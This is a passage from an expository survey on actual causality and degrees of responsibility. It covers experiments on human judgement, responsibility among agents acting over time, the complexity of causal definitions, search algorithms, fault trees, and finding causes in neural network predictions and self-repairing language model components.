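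Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that, in experiments, people's judgements qualitatively follow the degree of responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues also conclude from experiments that people will hold several members of a group fully responsible for one result and don't limit themselves to dividing a fixed total. This counts against the Shapley value as a description of ordinary judgement.

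*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people's judgements of a team member's responsibility depended on how many ways the member could have become decisive, as well as on the fewest changes needed. The degree leaves out the number of ways. The teams' members had different roles. Some pairs were complements, where both had to succeed for the pair to contribute, and others were substitutes, where one success was enough. For example, suppose a team needs player 3 and at least one of players 1 and 2 to succeed, and all three fail. Player 3 would have been decisive if either of the others had succeeded, while player 1 would have been decisive only if player 3 had. Their degrees are both 1/2, but a measure that counts the ways would give player 3 more responsibility.

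Lagnado and colleagues propose that people judge responsibility by combining pivotality (how close a member came to making a difference to the result) and criticality (how important the member seemed before anyone acted). Their model accounted for earlier results, and a new experiment that varied both factors supported it. On this view, people would hold the chair with five votes more responsible than an ordinary member, because the committee depended more on the chair from the start.

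These findings are about what people say, so they can't show that a division is fair, but they do help predict which divisions people will accept. If a committee announced a Shapley share of 1/6 for each supporter after a 6–5 vote, the public might still hold all six fully responsible.

### Agents who act over time

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies agents that all act at each of a series of time steps. Unlike voters in a single vote, these agents can react to what happened earlier. Each agent sees only part of the situation and chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that depends on what it has observed so far.

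Such policies create new difficulties for the definitions. Suppose a bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine. An assassin sees which drink he chooses and poisons the other. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would live if the poison stayed in the wine and the antidote were put there too. Yet the bodyguard could not have saved him by choosing the wine, since the assassin would then have poisoned the water.

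Triantafyllou and colleagues begin with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. For each action in the set, they then check whether the agent would have had the same information in the changed scenario as before. If so, the action is part of the cause, and otherwise it is part of the contingency. In this example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so that action is the only cause.

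Their other complaint is that an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility by being more determined to do harm. An assassin poisons a victim's water at his first opportunity. If he would not have tried again, his degree is 1. If he would have used a second opportunity after missing the first, the analyst has to change two actions to save the victim, and his degree falls to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore don't count the agent's own actions in the contingency. They also average over all the causes instead of using only the most favourable one:

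responsibility of agent i = Σ b × (m / n) / Σ b

The sums run over every pair of a cause and its contingency. For each pair, m is the number of agent i's actions in the cause; n is the number of actions in the cause and contingency, excluding agent i's actions in the contingency; and b is a weight the analyst chooses. Both assassins now have a responsibility of 1.

When the committee votes 11–0, an equally weighted average gives each member 1/11 of the responsibility, the same as the Shapley share. But if the chair has five votes, the average gives the chair 18% and each ordinary member 8%, while the Shapley shares are 45% and 5.5%. The result therefore depends on the weights, which the formula doesn't determine.

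The correction for determined agents also covers only an agent's own actions. Suppose a second assassin was waiting to poison the water if the first did not. The contingency then includes the second assassin's inaction, which the correction doesn't cover, so the first assassin's responsibility falls to 1/2. It is hard to see why he should be half as responsible because a colleague, rather than he himself, was ready to try again.

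Triantafyllou and colleagues used simulations of the card game Goofspiel to test how much these problems matter. In games with 12 actions, most runs had at least 13 causes under the modified definition. In most runs, at least four of those causes were like the bodyguard's choice, because a smaller set of changes and fixed actions would have been enough. At least two actions counted as parts of causes even though the agent would have had different information in the changed scenario. Correcting for both problems changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

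Measures that average over all causes also require the analyst to find them all. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) finds causes with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of actions first, and then calculates responsibility from those causes. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, give the first algorithm proven to list every cause under the modified definition. It works backwards from the outcome that did not happen, and they found it practical for models of up to 15 variables. They argue that responsibility scores need such a list, but the basic degree of responsibility needs only the smallest cause that includes the event.

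### Causal share and moral or legal responsibility

None of these figures measures guilt. Suppose the 11 members choose among three options, a tie counts as no decision, and option A wins by 5–3–3. Each supporter of A has a degree of responsibility of 1, because one defection would have produced a tie. Each of the six opponents has a degree of 1/2 for A's victory, because if two of the three people who voted for B had voted for C, A and C would have tied at five. The Albantakis account also includes opponents, since its cause consists of all five votes for A and two votes for each of the other options. It is reasonable to count opponents' votes as causes, because splitting the opposition helped A win, but it would be absurd to blame people on that ground alone for a decision they voted against.

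Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the agent's alternatives out of their definitions of responsibility and blame. In their example, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame, in this sense, for the deaths from the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

A London police siege discussed by Lagnado and colleagues shows how far causal and legal responsibility can differ. Three marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police, and each of his three wounds was enough to kill him. Each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the death. The barrister has a degree of 1, because the marksmen would not have fired if he had not aimed at them. An inquest found that the police had fired lawfully, so the marksmen caused the death but were not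 legally responsible for it. The barrister was drunk and suicidal, and his degree of 1 does not settle how much he was to blame.

The law is sometimes stricter than the causal analysis. In an example from Halpern, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If 80 kg was enough to kill them, the modified definition counts only A as a cause, because B's 60 kg made no difference. Halpern says the law would typically treat B as a contributor too. He suggests using blame, which takes account of what B could have expected. If B thought A was equally likely to dump 50 kg or 100 kg, B's degree of blame is 1/2, because its 60 kg would have made the difference only if A had dumped 50 kg. No measure here gives B the 37.5% that its share of the pollutant might suggest, so a court that wants to divide damages by weight needs a legal reason to do so.

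Legal responsibility also depends on duties that existed before anyone acted. Lagnado and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Cane, who argues that it makes sense to hold people responsible for the past only because they failed to meet such duties. If one committee member's job was to check whether the proposal was safe, that member may be more to blame than the other ten, although each of the 11 votes has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

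## Finding causes in large systems and neural networks

A unanimous vote of 11 people has 462 causes under the modified HP definition, and a neural network has far more parts than that vote has voters. Finding every cause requires searching through combinations of parts, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts.

### Why exact search grows so quickly

Under the modified definition, the analyst can change a variable, hold it at its actual value, or let it follow its equation, so n on-off variables have 3ⁿ combinations. Five variables have 243, fifteen have about 14 million, and the 128 needed to follow an eight-element animat through fifteen updates have about 10⁶¹. Variables with more than two values have even more combinations because the analyst can change each one in more ways.

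The computation needed for the causal account of Albantakis and colleagues also grows quickly with the size of the system. A system of eight elements has 255 occurrences before an update and 255 after it, which gives 65,025 pairs to compare in each direction. For each pair, the analyst must also find the cut that does the least damage. If both occurrences contain all eight elements, there are 833,247 ways to cut the link between them into two parts, and the method also allows three or more parts.

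PyPhi, the software for these calculations, can in practice do a full analysis of Φ only for systems of up to about 10 to 12 elements, according to the 2018 paper that introduced it. A causal account of one transition takes less computation, but the amount grows for the same reasons.

Sparse wiring makes causes easier to find because only an element's direct inputs can be part of its cause. A gate with three inputs has seven candidate causes, however large the circuit is. The number of joint occurrences still doubles with each added element, though. An analyst can consider only those up to a certain size, but then can't rule out that larger ones have causes of their own.

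### How hard the problem is in theory

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the problem's size in the worst case. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if someone can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", and in co-NP if someone can quickly check the evidence for a "no". "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a power of that size. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

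To check a cause under the modified definition, the analyst must show that some witness makes the outcome depend on the candidate. This problem is in NP because running the model once is enough to verify a witness. The analyst must also show that no smaller part of the candidate has a witness. This problem is in co-NP because one witness for a smaller part is enough to refute the claim.

The earlier definitions add a sufficiency clause, so a witness must pass many more checks. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) prove that the 2005 change to this clause made the problem harder. The table uses their complexity classes, where Σ₁ᴾ is NP and Π₁ᴾ is co-NP. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of the form "some choice passes every check", and Π₂ᴾ contains the same problems with the yes and no answers swapped. A problem is in Dₖᴾ if its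 answer is "yes" exactly when a Σₖᴾ problem and a Πₖᴾ problem both have the answer "yes".

| Definition | On-off variables | Variables with any number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated (2005), single events only | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Updated (2005), causes of any size | D₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified (2015), causes of any size | D₁ᴾ-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

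Some papers describe the modified definition as NP-complete. That fits only single events, which have no smaller parts to check.

Computing a degree of responsibility takes a few more steps. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues use a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible degrees by testing whether the degree is at least some value. With 1,001 voters, about ten such tests are enough, although each may be hard.

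If these classes are related as most computer scientists believe, these results imply that no method is fast on every model. A method could still be fast on a particular model.

### Finding one smallest cause

Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) turned the search for causes into an optimization problem. They write the model's equations as linear constraints, which standard software can solve. For example, C = A ∧ B becomes C ≤ A, C ≤ B and C ≥ A + B − 1, with every variable equal to 0 or 1. The software looks for the fewest changes that prevent the outcome, while holding other variables at their actual values where that helps. The answer is minimal because any smaller part of it that also worked would have been a better solution.

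This method needs every equation in the model, works only with on-off variables, and returns one smallest cause. That cause is enough to show how few events would have had to change. But if the outcome has other causes, those may be the ones that someone could have prevented.

### Approximate search

The basic method in *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) needs much less information. It requires only a way to run interventions, such as a simulator, and a rule for scoring how close each intervention comes to preventing the outcome. It first changes each variable alone, then keeps the interventions that score best, adds another variable to each, and repeats. The number kept at each step is the beam size. A larger beam takes more computation but misses fewer causes.

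In the rock-throwing case, no single change prevents the bottle from breaking. With a beam size of three, the method keeps the changes to Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and Suzy's hit. At the next step, it finds that the bottle doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock is kept from hitting, so her throw is a cause.

A second method also uses the wiring. It starts with the direct inputs to the outcome, finds which changes to them would prevent it, and then replaces the changed inputs with their own inputs. This resembles the backtracking used for animats, but at each step the method continues to hold the same variables fixed and tests the change against the final outcome, so it doesn't assume that a cause of a cause is a cause. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version finds every cause under the modified definition, and that only causes remain once it has removed the sets that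 aren't minimal.

They tested the methods on a security model in which several attackers try to steal a computer's master key. With ten attackers, the model has 113 variables, but the exact version found all the causes in about 1.2 seconds because most variables have few inputs and each cause involves only one or two attackers. The basic method was much worse at finding all the causes. With five attackers and a beam size of eight, using the wiring raised the score for matching the correct list by 90 points out of 100.

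For noisy systems, Reyd and colleagues run each intervention repeatedly but stop once its effect is clear, saving the remaining runs for doubtful cases. This reduced the number of runs by up to 37% with little loss of accuracy. The scoring rule is a weaker point, because the analyst has to invent one for each system and they offer no general way to do so.

### Working backward with witness maps

Woydt and colleagues start from the outcome that didn't happen. In the rock-throwing case, this is the bottle staying intact, and their algorithm works as follows:

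1. It finds which values of the direct inputs would leave the bottle intact. Neither rock may hit.
2. Billy's rock did not hit, so the algorithm can hold that variable at its actual value. Suzy's rock did hit and would have to change, so her hit is a cause.
3. It replaces Suzy's hit with its own input, her throw, and keeps Billy's miss. The bottle now stays intact only if she doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause.
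4. It continues until it has considered every useful set of earlier variables, and discards any cause that contains a smaller one.

The sets form a network called a witness map. For each set, the algorithm computes every combination of values that fits the opposite outcome, so it can check a candidate by looking it up instead of trying alternative values one by one. Woydt and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns every cause under the modified definition and nothing else. The exact method of Reyd and colleagues has the same guarantee, although Woydt and colleagues describe their algorithm as the first to have it.

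They tested it on 390 random networks of 3 to 15 on-off variables, made of AND and OR gates with some inputs reversed, and it completed all of them. At 15 variables, the average time was 0.3 seconds with a quarter of the possible connections present, 18 seconds with half, and 773 seconds with three-quarters. The slowest run took about 1,600 seconds. The method was typically more than ten times faster than brute force, but slower than methods that look for only one cause.

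In the worst case, the algorithm still needs about 3ᵃ checks, where a is the number of variables that can affect the outcome. Shortcuts that don't affect the result removed over 97% of the sets in networks with at least ten variables and at least half of the connections. Memory was a stricter limit. Runs with 16 variables failed on a machine with 32 GB, and doubling the memory would allow only about one more variable, because each on-off variable doubles the number of combinations to store.

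The difficulty of finding causes depends on more than the number of variables. The 113-variable security model is sparse and regular, while the 16-variable random networks can be dense. An analyst choosing a method should therefore consider how many inputs each element has, as well as how many elements there are.

### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how component failures could combine to make a system fail. A fault tree contains AND and OR gates but no NOT gates, so an additional failure can never repair the system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows that this makes the modified definition much easier to apply.

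The paper's example is a "fish doorbell" in Utrecht. People watch an underwater camera and alert a lock operator when fish are waiting to pass. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the operator fail to act. When all three fail, the lock would open only if the electricity were restored and either the public or the operator acted. The causes are the electricity failure together with the public's failure, and the electricity failure together with the operator's. One of the paper's worked examples pairs the public's failure with the operator's, which appears to be a slip, since the lock would still have no electricity if both had acted.

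To check a proposed cause, the analyst repairs all of its failures and confirms that the system works, then restores the failures one at a time and confirms that the system fails each time. A cause with ten failures needs eleven tests. Holding other variables at their actual values never helps, because it can only stop a repair from spreading. Caltais and colleagues prove that checking a cause takes polynomial time under the modified definition but is NP-complete under the two earlier ones.

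Listing all the causes can still take exponential time, partly because there may be so many. Under the modified definition, a unanimous vote of 1,001 people has more than 10²⁹⁹ causes, too many for any algorithm to write down.

The lack of NOT gates also removes a problem with choosing variables. In the forest fire example, adding variables such as "lightning without a match", which require NOT gates, changed what counted as a cause under the modified definition. In a fault tree, the causes among the basic failures depend only on which combinations make the system fail, not on how the engineer arranges the gates.

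The earlier definitions lack this stability. Suppose the electricity and the public fail but the operator is available. An engineer could write the rule for the lock as "electricity fails, or public and operator both fail" or, equivalently, as "electricity or public fails, and electricity or operator fails". If the model includes a variable for each part of the rule, the original definition counts the public's failure as a cause only in the second version.

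Fault-tree analysts look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of failures that bring the system down. If we collapse the gates into a single rule, the cut sets that occurred are the minimally sufficient sets that the Albantakis account uses as causes. The modified definition instead gives the smallest sets of repairs that would have kept the system running. Engineers have algorithms for finding both kinds of set.

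### Causes of a network's output

The toy image classifier of Albantakis and colleagues has three pixels, A, B and C. Detector D responds to a single lit pixel, S to two neighbouring lit pixels, and L to a line of three. If only C is lit, D turns on and S and L stay off.

| Detector's state | Cause in the Albantakis account (bits) | Causes under the modified HP definition |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1 | ABC = 001 (1.415) | A = 0; B = 0; C = 1 |
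| S = 0 | B = 0 (0.415) | B = 0 |
| L = 0 | A = 0 or B = 0, undetermined (0.193) | A = 0 with B = 0 |

The dark pixels matter as much as the lit one, because a second lit pixel would have turned D off. C = 1 by itself does not count as having an effect on D, because lighting C lowers the probability that D is on from 3/8 to 1/4 when the other pixels are unspecified. A map showing only where the image was bright would therefore leave out most of the explanation.

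Three pixels form only seven non-empty sets, but the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 black-and-white image form about 10²³⁶. Analysts of larger classifiers therefore have to group pixels into regions, search only some of the sets, or use inputs with fewer variables.

Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, take the last approach, joining a causal model of the input features to a trained network. The causes they find are input features, not units inside the network.

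In their example, a bank's network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor or unsecured exposure. Without the high expenses, the score would fall to 0.41, so they are a cause of the high-risk result. Removing the negative cashflow doesn't lower the score enough, because the equations imply that this applicant would then have unsecured exposure. If the analyst removes the negative cashflow but holds unsecured exposure at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so the negative cashflow is a cause too.

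To avoid trying every combination, their algorithm leaves some variables undecided and calculates upper and lower limits for the network's output. If every output in that range gives the original prediction, the algorithm discards all those combinations at once. If every output gives a different prediction, it has found a witness. Otherwise, it decides one more variable and recalculates the limits. Strobel and colleagues prove that this finds every cause and, for each one, the fewest variables the analyst must hold to reveal it.

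They tested it on random causal models of 6 to 34 on-off features, with nine runs for each size and a limit of three minutes per run. The outcome counted as prevented if the network's output, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, moved by more than 0.3. All runs finished on models with up to 28 features. At 28 features, there are 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations to consider, and the median time was 34.5 seconds. A third of the runs timed out at 30 features, and all timed out at 34. With 20 features, the median was 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for exhaustive search. Wherever both methods finished, they found the same causes.

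The outcome had several causes in 69% of the 115 completed runs, one in 13% and none in 18%. An outcome has no cause here when no allowed change to the features moves the output far enough. Increasing the number of hidden units from 96 to 8,160 barely affected the running time, because only the features are candidate causes. The search would be much larger if it had to include the hidden units too.

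The researchers also tested a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for checks on whether their benefits are correct. Their algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds per household and found a median of 23 causes. When they treated the features as independent, the median rose to 50 causes, of which 14.9% were spurious according to their model of the benefit rules. Even the correct list would be too long for most people to use, so an analyst would have to shorten it, perhaps by keeping only the features that a household or caseworker could change.

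### Explaining image classifiers

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) treats the pixels as variables that directly determine the classifier's output, and adapts Halpern's earlier definition of explanation. Roughly, an explanation is a minimal set of pixel values that guarantees the label in every image the user considers possible and is part of an actual cause of the label.

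How many pixels are needed to guarantee a label depends on which images the user considers. Few small sets of pixels would guarantee a label across every possible pattern, including random noise, but a much smaller region may be enough if the user considers only realistic brain scans. Chockler and Halpern argue that their definition can also explain why a classifier found no tumour, which is difficult for methods that look for the pixels showing an object.

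This kind of explanation shows what was enough to produce the label, whereas Strobel and colleagues look for what would have prevented it. An image can contain several regions that are each enough for the same label. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2025) look for several of these explanations by repeatedly querying the classifier, though Strobel and colleagues point out that this method treats the features as independent.

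### Components that can replace one another

Interpretability researchers often want to know which internal parts of a network produced an output. They may switch off a unit or an attention head (a component that moves information between words), or replace its activity with activity recorded on another input. If the output changes, they count the component as a cause. This is a but-for test, and it fails for the same reasons it does in logic gates.

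In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Aaron Mueller warns that when two components are each enough to produce an output, researchers may miss both. A diagram that links each component to the next may also wrongly suggest that an early component caused the output, because dependence inside networks is generally not transitive.

Many components of language models can compensate for one another. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed much less took over the copying. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate.

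Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in models of several families and sizes, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Some of it came from the model's final normalization step, which rescales the combined signal. When removing a component makes that signal smaller, this step amplifies what remains, without any other component taking over the removed one's function.

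To interpret such a result, the researcher needs to know what the other component was doing before the intervention. Suppose that a model gives the right name if its heads supply a total signal of at least 1:

| | Signal from head A | Signal from head B | B's signal if A is off | Causes under the modified HP definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | 2 | 2 | 2 | A with B |
| Preemption | 2 | 0 | 2 | A |

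Switching off A leaves the total signal at 2 in both the preemption and overdetermination cases, so this test alone can't distinguish them. If the researcher also holds B at its actual signal, the total falls to 0 in the preemption case but stays at 2 in the overdetermination case.

Recording B's activity before and after switching off A is therefore an easy and useful check. It works less well when the backup consists of many small changes spread across the network. The researcher can hold all later components at their actual values, but this also blocks any effect that A has through them.

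The number of groups of components to test grows quickly with group size. The small GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. If three heads are each enough for an output, removing only one or two heads at a time will not reveal any of them.

The result can also depend on whether a head's activity is replaced with zero, its average or its activity on another sentence. Under the modified definition, one alternative value that changes the output is enough to show dependence, so a head may still be a cause even if one replacement leaves the output unchanged. But some replacements put the network into states it would never normally enter. A researcher who relies on such a replacement should say so, as with the train that was on neither track.

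### What a partial search can support

If changing some components prevents the outcome while any other components held fixed keep their actual values, the changed components contain a cause. The analyst can claim this even after searching only a small part of the network. To claim that all the changed components form one cause, the analyst must also show that no smaller group of them would prevent the outcome, whichever other components are held fixed. When Strobel and colleagues ignored the dependencies between features, 74% of the sets they found prevented the outcome but were larger than necessary.

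If a search fails and the method was complete up to a certain size, the analyst can say only that there is no cause of that size or smaller. In the networks studied by Strobel and colleagues, a search limited to causes with at most eight features would have found only 59% of all the causes. If the method was approximate, the analyst can say only that it found no cause, and should report what the search covered.

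A partial search can still give a lower bound on a component's degree of responsibility. If the component belongs to a confirmed cause of size three, its degree of responsibility is at least 1/3. A smaller cause that the search missed could only raise this figure.

Some errors in the wiring diagram are more serious than others. Reyd and colleagues tested their exact method on 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, after restricting the search or altering the diagram.

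| Restriction or error | Models for which it found exactly the right causes |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tracing back at most two levels | 87% |
| Tracing back at most one level | 28% |
| One or two false connections added per variable | 100% |
| Up to one connection missing per variable | 40% |
| Up to two connections missing per variable | 14% |

False connections made the search slower but didn't change the result, so an analyst who isn't sure whether two parts are connected should include the connection. Deleting weak connections to simplify a network is riskier, because a backup may use a connection that was almost inactive on the occasion being studied.

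Simplifying a model can also change which events count as causes, even if the model still predicts every output correctly. In the ranch vote, a₂'s vote for the round-up is only part of a cause when the model contains just the votes and the result. Halpern adds three variables that record what each of the three voting rules did. The rule that lets a₁ decide alone was inactive, so the analyst can now hold it inactive while changing a₂'s vote. The majority then keeps everyone home, which makes a₂'s vote a cause by itself. This test was impossible in the simpler model because it had no variable for that rule.

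The analyst can test a cause found in a simplified model by making the same intervention in the full network while holding the corresponding components at their recorded values. If the output changes as predicted, the dependence also holds in the network. If it doesn't, or if nothing in the network corresponds to a variable held fixed in the simplified model, the analyst has found a cause only in the simplified model.
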